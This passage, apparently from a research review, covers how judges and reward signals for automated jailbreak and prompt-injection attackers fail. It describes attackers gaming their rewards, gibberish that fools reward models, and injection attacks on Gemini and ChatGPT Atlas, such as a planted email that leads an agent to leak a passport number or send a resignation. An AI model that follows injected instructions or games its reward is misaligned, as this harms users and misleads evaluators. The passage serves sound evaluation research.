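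JADES did best. It splits a request into weighted sub-questions, scores each one using the relevant sentences in the reply, and adds up the weighted scores. For the pancake recipe, the sub-questions might cover ingredients, quantities and cooking time, so a confident introduction that answers none of them would add nothing to the score.

On JailbreakQR, JADES agreed with people on 92.3% of replies and wrongly accepted 5.8% of failures. StrongREJECT agreed on 89.5% and the HarmBench classifier on 88.3%. JADES and StrongREJECT also ranked first and second on JailMeter-Eva, at 95.2% and 93.0%. JailbreakBench's judge, which gives a single overall verdict, agreed with people on 85.5% of the JailMeter-Eva replies. This is a modest improvement over the 78% that an evaluator would have scored by rejecting everything, since only 73 of the 330 replies were successes. When the judge reported a success,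 it was right 64.7% of the time.

JailbreakQR and JADES share the same developers, as do JailMeter-Eva and JailMeter. People who design an evaluator and commission labels for it may build the same idea of success into both. This could partly explain JADES's lead on JailbreakQR, but not its lead on JailMeter-Eva, where any such advantage would have favored JailMeter. The comparison is also some evidence that the StrongREJECT instructions still work with a different judge model.

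Even JADES would work poorly as the sole reward in a hard search. In the opening example, with 100 real successes among 10,000 prompts, a false-positive rate of 5.8% would mean rewarding 574 failures and about 90 successes. This estimate may be too pessimistic, because many failures in a real search are plain refusals, which are easier to recognise than the failures in these datasets.

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) provides figures for newer models. Its system uses GPT-5.4-mini to score each reply separately on whether it complies, whether it addresses the original goal, and how many items from a list of harmful content it contains. A reply counts as a success only if it passes all three thresholds. Team members labelled 600 replies from Grok 4.3, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

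The system agreed with the final human labels on 89.0% of replies. It scored 2.3% of failures as successes and 23.6% of successes as failures, so the leaderboard probably understates how often attacks work. Agreement was 86% before the team reread the 84 disagreements, without knowing the earlier verdicts, and changed 18 labels. Because the team reread only disagreements, the review could only raise agreement, and it left uncorrected any replies that both the system and the first reader had misjudged.

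A missed success discards a good prompt, so the attacker has to find another, while a false success gives the attacker a useless example to imitate. Requiring three scores to agree reduces false successes but increases misses. This is usually a good trade-off for a reward, unless the misses are concentrated in one kind of success. The system missed a third of successes in biology and 11.4% in cybersecurity, so an attacker trained on its labels would get a weaker signal in biology.

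Even with a low false-positive rate, an automatic scorer's reported successes can all be false, as happened with the two best-defended models. The team labelled 100 random replies each from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and in the final labels none of the 200 was a success. The system had flagged two as successes, both from GPT-5.5. A search against a strong target starts from much the same position, with few or no real successes.

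This validation used only attacks that were fixed in advance. Timm and colleagues left out methods that adapt to a live target because they considered them too expensive for a test of this size. The error rates were therefore measured on replies that no search had selected for a high score.

### Replies that have already passed one judge

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) argues that judges fail under the conditions in which researchers use them. The experiments used 100 requests from HarmBench, four open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, and five attacks that involve a judge to different degrees. Plain requests, GCG and PAIR ran without a judge's feedback in this set-up. Best-of-N makes random character changes to a request, up to 10,000 times, and picks the reply that a judge scores as most harmful. The fifth attack was GCG with the judge reward from *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on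 Large Language Models*.

People rated 6,642 of the replies from 1 (explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and ratings of 3 or higher counted as harmful. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, four established judges did only slightly better on average than guessing. With plain requests, the HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time on replies from Llama-3.1-8B and 58% on replies from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model.

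Changing the judges' thresholds did not help. The researchers checked this with the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a judge scores a random harmful reply above a random harmless one. Guessing gives an area of 0.5. For JailJudge on Llama-3.1-8B, the area ranged from 0.48 on the judge-guided version of GCG to 0.64 on ordinary GCG.

These numbers seem to contradict Mu's, where the same HarmBench classifier matched human labels on 88.3% of replies. Much of the gap probably comes from the choice of replies to label. To save money, the researchers labelled only those that a fine-tuned version of StrongREJECT had already scored above 0.5. This removed the failed attacks that StrongREJECT had scored correctly and kept the ones it had wrongly scored as successes.

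Suppose 900 of 1,000 replies are refusals that any judge recognises, and the other 100 are an even mix of real answers and convincing imitations. A judge that guesses on those 100 has an accuracy of 50% on them and 95% overall. The overall figure estimates the judge's accuracy on an ordinary batch of replies, but the 50% is more relevant late in a search, when some judge has already accepted most of the surviving candidates. Easy refusals can't fully explain high accuracy, however, because JailMeter-Eva leaves refusals out and the better evaluators still did well on it.

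The study is weaker evidence that prompt optimisation in particular makes judges misclassify replies. On Llama-3.1-8B, replies to plain, unoptimised requests were among the hardest to classify. Repeated sampling and the StrongREJECT filter could produce the same pattern by selecting the rare replies that a judge misclassifies.

The researchers also found that human ratings of harm did not rise as optimisation went on. The attacks may still have succeeded more often, because the ratings cover only replies that had passed the filter and would stay flat if an attack produced more successes of the same severity. The researchers suggest that attacks mainly break the refusal and do not make the content that follows more harmful.

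In one comparison, correcting for judge errors moved Best-of-N from the highest success rate to the lowest. The researchers multiplied each attack's success rate by the judge's precision, the share of reported successes that people confirmed. This correction is rough because precision describes single replies, while a success rate counts requests. If each reported success has a 0.3 probability of being real, independently of the others, a request with one reported success has a 30% chance of containing a real one, but a request with five has an 83% chance. The researchers therefore recommend collecting several accepted replies per request rather than stopping at the first. Chen and colleagues instead end the search at GPT-4's first approval.

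Adding more judges is a less promising remedy because some judges tend to make the same mistakes as the others. When the researchers tested each judge on replies that all the other judges got wrong, accuracy for three of them fell from between 51% and 59% to between 17% and 30%. On some requests, the judges were almost unanimous and consistently disagreed with people.

Human verdicts also avoid a problem that arose with Llama Guard in Pratap and colleagues' audit. If a defense filter uses the same test as the grader, it blocks everything the grader would count as a success. For this reason, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had people judge success in *Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain*. The judges could not read every reply, so in some tests the researchers first discarded replies that contained refusal phrases or too few words typical of a harmful answer. This made the resulting success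 rate a lower bound. The filter in *A Coin Flip for Safety* has a similar limitation, since human readers never saw any success that StrongREJECT missed.

### Whether embedding scores do better

Evidence of this kind led Mohammedalamen and colleagues to use embedding similarity and refusal words instead of a judge. It is a reason to doubt judges, but it doesn't show that similarity agrees better with human labels.

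The human-label comparisons by Souly, Mu, Timm and their colleagues and in *A Coin Flip for Safety* don't include an embedding score, so they don't test the similarity half of the metric. Human labels have been used to test the refusal-word half, and most of the results are unfavourable. In the test by Lu and colleagues, keywords rejected about two thirds of the real successes, and a score that also requires high similarity would reject those replies too.

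Lu and colleagues' genetic search at first used an embedding model to compare the target's replies with a desired output. Once they added long role-play instructions to the prompts, the embedding model scored the replies inaccurately and sent the search in the wrong direction. They replaced it with a language model that rated similarity from 1 to 10. This is the most direct report of an embedding score failing as a reward, but they give no figures, and their desired output was an agreeing opening, not a full stored answer. Chen and colleagues' tests provide indirect evidence for stored answers, since PAIR's replies scored well on similarity but badly with GPT-4.

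A direct test would take little work. The human labels from *A Coin Flip for Safety* are public and cover 100 requests, so researchers would need only a stored answer for each request and the similarity of every labelled reply to that answer. They could then compare the embedding score's area under the ROC curve with the judges' on the same replies. This comparison would still favour the embedding score in one respect, because the replies come from attacks that did not try to raise similarity. A fair test of the score as a reward would add replies from a search that tried to raise it.

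## Audits of attackers that exploit their reward

An attacker trained only to avoid refusals can earn the full reward by never asking for anything forbidden. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) observed this in *SEMA*, where the attacker writes all its turns in a conversation in advance and its reward depends on the target's last reply. In one run, they replaced their usual reward with a check for refusal phrases. The attacker learned to ask harmless questions, such as how to write algorithms. The targets refused none of them, and a language-model judge counted no successes.

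Nasr and colleagues describe a less obvious case from their attack on StruQ, a defence that trains a model to ignore instructions hidden in the data it processes. They tested whether added text could make the model print a particular phrase instead of doing its task, and scored each attempt by the probability the model assigned to that phrase. When the attacker could choose the phrase as well as the text around it, it quickly learned to repeat one string many times. A model that has just read the same word two hundred times will probably write it again, whether or not it would obey a hidden instruction, so the higher score was not evidence that the defence had failed.

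StruQ did turn out to be weak. When Nasr and colleagues used a fixed phrase, the attacker succeeded in every case they tried, mostly by imitating system-level instructions. The repetition was still bad evidence of this weakness, and the score alone was not enough to tell it from a real attack.

They advise researchers to match the score closely to real success and to look at what the attacks do instead of relying on one number. They also checked all of their own attacks by hand for this kind of exploit. Against Data Sentinel, another defence, the attacker's score stayed low, then jumped once the attacker had found a few partial successes and refined them. This break was real, but an attacker that discovers a flaw in its scorer could produce the same jump, so checking the training curve can't replace reading the attacks.

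Reading the prompts also showed that two automatic measures of variety were misleading in the work of Bullwinkel and colleagues. Their attacker kept presenting its requests as research for a thriller. When they added a bonus for less predictable wording, both measures improved. SelfBLEU, which measures shared wording, fell from 0.42 to 0.30, and the average embedding distance between prompts rose from 0.30 to 0.34. But the changes to the prompts were mostly superficial, such as replacing the thriller with a documentary or a training course. Attack success fell from 83.9% to 73.4%.

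### Three tests of a reward

The most detailed audit comes from the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, whose researchers published *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* in 2026. They train an attacker against guardrails for financial services. In early evaluations, they checked its apparent wins by hand and found that the reward could overstate the number of real ones. They propose three tests:

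- **Informativeness:** does the reward distinguish stronger attempts from weaker ones?
- **Validity:** does it reflect a violation that really happened?
- **Goal integrity:** was that violation the one the attacker was supposed to cause?

A reward can meet two of these criteria and fail the third. For the pancake chatbot, a strict yes-or-no check for the recipe is valid and on target, but it gives every failure the same score. If the server crashes and the scorer counts the empty reply as a success, the reward is invalid. If the chatbot refuses to give the recipe but gives out the head chef's phone number, it has broken a different rule from the one under test.

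The bank's scorer rates how well each reply complies with the policy, from 0 to 1, and the attacker's reward is 1 minus that rating. A rating below 0.25 counts as a break. The graded ratings are meant to satisfy the first test.

#### Failed measurements

If the target returns an empty reply or the program can't parse the scorer's output, the program records full compliance, which means a reward of zero. It then removes the attempt before training.

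The removal matters because a reward of zero would still affect training. Suppose that 11 of the 12 prompts for one goal earn 0.5 and the server drops the twelfth request. If that prompt stayed in the group with a reward of zero, its advantage under the bank's formula would be about −1.9. Training would then discourage it because of a network fault and slightly encourage the other 11 for no reason. With the prompt removed, the remaining rewards are all equal, and the program discards the group as uninformative.

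#### Checking that the prompt contains what it should

One of the bank's targets is a detector of personal information. The attacker must write a text that contains a prescribed value, such as a particular name or phone number, in a form that the detector misses. Because the reward depends on the detector's confidence, the attacker can also earn it by leaving the value out, in which case the detector is correct to find nothing.

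The bank's training reward therefore gives no credit unless a direct text match finds the value in the prompt. A direct match can be too strict, though, because a phone number with unusual separators is still readable but no longer matches. The researchers compared more flexible checks on 800 examples from the attacker:

| Check | Missed a value that was there | Accepted a value that was not |
|---|---|---|
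| Earlier language-model verdicts | 11.0% | 13.5% |
| Transcription and matching | 19.0% | 5.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.5% | 3.0% |
| Jev | 3.0% | 2.5% |

The transcription method turns the prompt into an image, has a model read it back, and looks for the value in the result. Jev is a commercial "decision model", built to choose between answers instead of writing text. The errors in the last column reward cheating, while those in the middle column throw away valid attacks.

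Jev and Opus had similar error rates on 1,200 examples adapted from a public dataset. Opus missed fewer values (1.7% against 2.0%), and Jev wrongly accepted fewer (1.5% against 2.2%). The practical difference is speed, with a median of 0.18 seconds for Jev and 3.6 seconds for Opus. An attacker trained against either check could learn to write more texts that the check wrongly accepts, and this comparison doesn't measure that risk.

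### False wins credited by a judge

For other targets, Opus 4.8 judged whether the reply broke the policy. The bank's researchers looked for wins where Opus's explanation suggested some other kind of bad behaviour, and found 274. One researcher then read the goal, the success criterion and the reply in each case, and confirmed that the attacker had not achieved its goal in any of them.

This shows that a strong judge can fail the third test, but not how often, because the researchers selected the cases for signs of error and do not say how many wins they searched. The selection also depended on Opus's explanations, so it would have missed any false win that Opus justified convincingly.

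False wins can also affect which goals the attacker works on. The bank's program introduces less specific goals as wins accumulate, so false wins could bring those goals in too early. The researchers add that the program may generate a goal again because that goal earned an undeserved reward.

The researchers gave Jev the 274 known false wins and the text of the policy, and Jev rejected 223 of them (81.4%). In a general sample of recorded replies, it rejected 33.5% of the breaks that Opus had credited. This comparison matters because a judge that rejected nearly everything would also do well on the 274 cases. The researchers caution that these cases cannot show whether Jev recognises real breaks.

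They also tested two open models against Opus's verdicts. Laya, a 421-million-parameter model, agreed with Opus on 52.7% of replies at first and on 92.3% after training on Opus's verdicts. CLM-8B, which had no such training, agreed on 69.3%, and Jev agreed on 80.3%.

Laya's apparent lead over Jev probably comes from the different proportions of breaks in their tests. The published precision and recall imply that Opus labelled about 21% of the replies in Laya's test as breaks and about 57% in Jev's. If Jev made errors at the same rates on Laya's test, it would agree with Opus on about 92% of replies, the same as Laya.

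Agreement with Opus is also a doubtful goal because Opus is known to make mistakes. A model trained on its verdicts may learn to count the same failed attacks as successes. The researchers did not test Laya or CLM-8B on the 274 cases.

These comparisons all used recorded data. The researchers did not use any of the replacement judges in training, so their results don't show whether a better judge would produce a better attacker. They also point out that a judge's error does not prove that the attacker learned to exploit it. The bank's evidence of exploitation is therefore weaker than the evidence from the two cases at the start of this section, where the attacker's behaviour changed to fit the flaw.

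### Multiplying terms instead of adding them

One remedy for off-target credit is to make relevance a condition for earning any reward. Bullwinkel and colleagues have GPT-4.1 rate each reply from 0 to 10 on three scales: alignment with the original request (*a*), harmful content (*c*) and detail (*d*). The reward is

*R* = *a* × (*c* + *d*) / 200

An off-topic reply has *a* = 0 and earns nothing, however harmful or detailed it is. The formula is adapted partly from Feng and colleagues, who multiply half the alignment score by the sum of risk and detail, each on a scale from 0 to 1.

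These invented scores for the pancake chatbot compare the product with a plain average, (*a* + *c* + *d*) / 30. Here *c* measures how seriously the reply breaks any of the site's rules:

| Reply | *a* | *c* | *d* | Product | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most of the recipe | 9 | 8 | 7 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| A vague hint about the recipe | 8 | 4 | 2 | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| The head chef's home address | 0 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0.60 |
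| A long, harmless history of the dish | 5 | 0 | 10 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The average gives the address a higher reward than the hint, so the search would move towards prompts that expose the staff. Using the product instead reduces the address's reward to zero.

The last row shows that a detailed reply can earn a reward without any harmful content, because the formula still adds the harm and detail scores together. Here, the history scores slightly higher than the hint. Multiplying all three scores and dividing by 1,000 would give the history zero and the recipe 0.50, but the hint would earn only 0.06, leaving less signal for partial progress.

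Bullwinkel and colleagues guard against this gap with a stricter stopping rule, which ends a conversation early only if the reward exceeds 0.9. With whole-number ratings, a reply must get full marks for alignment and lose at most one point across harm and detail. A harmless reply can still get up to half the maximum reward, but that isn't enough to end the conversation as a success.

#### Evidence for the alignment term

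Feng and colleagues trained an attacker with and without the alignment score and tested both versions on three models. Without the score, average attack success as rated by a language-model judge fell from 67.5% to 50.4%, while the share of replies without a refusal rose. The attacker had started writing requests that the targets would answer but that no longer served the original goal.

This is good evidence that the reward should measure alignment, but it doesn't show that multiplying the scores works better than adding them, because the experiment removed the alignment score altogether. To test that, researchers would have to train one attacker on the product of the three scores and another on their sum.

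In their ablation, Bullwinkel and colleagues removed parts of the procedure for training an attacker and a defender together, such as the separate standardising of each score and the attacker's head start, but did not test the terms of the reward. Each removal made the defender less safe on average, though some of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs.

#### Fixed rules for known exploits

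Bullwinkel and colleagues use the same kind of product to score the attacker's prompt. They multiply its rating for faithfulness to the request by the sum of its ratings for coherence and for following the assigned strategy, so a fluent prompt about something else scores close to zero.

Even so, they needed fixed rules for exploits that the ratings did not reliably prevent. In conversations of several turns, the attacker often wrote the forbidden answer itself instead of asking for it. A program now sets the prompt score to zero if it finds signs of this, such as numbered lists or code blocks. Another rule sets the defender's reward to zero if more than 30% of the letters in its reply to an English request are non-Latin, because switching languages could otherwise produce a wrong score. Such rules are predictable and take little compute, but each covers only an exploit that someone has already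 thought of.

### Gibberish that outscored GPT-5

The products above still depend on ratings from a language model, and optimisation can find text that a learned scorer rates very differently from how people would. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) showed this for reward models, which developers train on human preferences and use to score a chatbot's answers during training. Its main target, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, ranked first on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for such models.

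They trained a language model to answer ordinary requests, but replaced every token it wrote according to a fixed random table before the reward model scored the text. The result was a jumble of code fragments, punctuation and words from several languages. The language model learned only from the scores. These are the averages on 100 test requests:

| Text | Mean score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | 17.48 |
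| Random tokens | −3.42 |
| Scrambled answers before training | −18.15 |
| Scrambled answers after training | 43.78 |

The trained model gave eight answers to each of 100 requests, and all 800 scored higher than GPT-5's answer to the same request. One request was for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog. The trained model's answer was gibberish but scored 43.75, while GPT-5's story scored 30.63.

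The low score for random tokens shows that training found particular patterns that the reward model scores highly, rather than a general preference for nonsense. The result also held for a second kind of token replacement (33.64) and for a reward model built on Qwen, where the two kinds of gibberish averaged 14.81 and 16.86 against 8.12 for GPT-5.

Audits that use only short samples can miss these patterns. With the second kind of replacement, the first 1,792 tokens of an answer scored about 7 on average, well below GPT-5's score, while the full 2,048 tokens scored above 30.

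Nothing in this experiment rewarded fluency. Zhang and colleagues switched off the KL penalty, which would have kept the language model close to its starting point. The penalty might not have helped much, because it applies to the text before the replacement, and that text could stay fluent even if the scrambled version did not. A perplexity limit on the text given to the reward model would be a more direct safeguard, but they did not test one.

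The attacker in this experiment wrote the scored text itself, which gave it more control than it has in a search for adversarial prompts. In a prompt search, the target writes the reply being scored, so the attacker would first have to make the target produce the gibberish. The repeated strings in Nasr and colleagues' case show that an attacker can sometimes control a reply this closely. A learned score for the prompt itself, such as a coherence rating, is easier to exploit because the attacker writes the prompt.

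The replacement table also gave the attacker little chance of writing normal text. The results therefore show that a search can find high-scoring gibberish from scores alone, but not that an ordinary attacker would drift towards it.

### Verified actions at Google and OpenAI

When the target can use tools, a program can check the target's actions instead of rating its text, as Nellessen and Kachman did in their simulated workplaces. Google and OpenAI have both described attackers that they train or run against their own agents with goals that can be checked this way.

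In the main scenario of Google DeepMind's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, a user asks Gemini to summarise an email that contains planted instructions. The conversation also contains private information, such as a passport number. The attack succeeds only if Gemini calls its email function with the attacker's address and the private information in the message. If Gemini only prints the function call as text, the attack fails. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's report on that family of models, likewise counts an attack as successful only if Gemini carries out the instructions and discloses the information.

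This criterion does well on two of the bank's tests. The violation has to happen and be the intended one, so an email to the wrong address or without the passport number doesn't count. But the criterion fails the first test because it gives every failed attempt the same score.

The Google researchers adapted an earlier attack called TAP to score replies by edit distance, the number of characters that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn a reply into the desired function call. If Gemini makes the right call but leaves out a nine-character passport number, the distance is nine. An unrelated summary would be much further away, so the search keeps the prompt that produced the closer reply. The researchers considered having a language model grade the replies, as the original TAP does, but found this unhelpful when the outcome is all or nothing. Two of their other attacks use the probability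 that Gemini assigns to the desired call.

Both measures are text scores that an attacker could exploit. A reply could print the function call as text and get an edit distance of zero without making the call. Such replies would waste search effort but not inflate the reported success rate, which counts only real function calls. The researchers also measure success on 500 conversations not used in the search, each with different private information, so an attack can't succeed by fitting one passport number. TAP with edit distance succeeded nearly 100% of the time in almost all scenarios against a version of Gemini 2.0 with no added defences. An imperfect text score can therefore guide a search well when only verified actions count as success.

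OpenAI faced the same lack of intermediate signals on a larger scale. Its *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacker trained with reinforcement learning against the company's browser agent. The attacker tries to make the agent carry out harmful tasks that can take tens or even hundreds of steps, and OpenAI describes the success signals as sparse and delayed. In one example, the user asked for an out-of-office reply, but a planted email made the agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead.

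Before committing to an attack, the attacker can send a draft to a simulator, which returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker then revises the draft and tries again, often several times. The record can show where an attempt went wrong without adding a graded term to the reward, so the attacker earns no reward for a record that merely looks promising. OpenAI does not publish the reward formula or explain how it verifies success, so outsiders cannot check the reward against the bank's three tests.

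Nasr and colleagues used written feedback similarly in their genetic search. They found that a yes-or-no score essentially reduced the search to random guessing, and that log-probability was not useful either. They therefore showed the attack-writing model the target's earlier outputs and a critic's score from 1 to 10. The critic's score also affected which attacks the search kept, so it could be exploited in a way that the written record alone cannot.

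Automatic checks on an agent's actions can also be wrong. Nasr and colleagues ran their human competition in AgentDojo, a benchmark that automatically checks whether an agent has carried out the attacker's task. They found cases where this check failed, and had human judges settle the competitors' appeals.

Many forbidden outcomes consist only of text. In some of these cases, a program can still check for a known secret. When the bank's attacker tries to extract a system's hidden instructions, the scorer looks in the reply for sequences of eight words or word fragments that match those instructions. The same check would work for the pancake chatbot if the site kept the recipe on file. Eight matching words in a row would be strong evidence of a leak, but the check would miss a paraphrased recipe.
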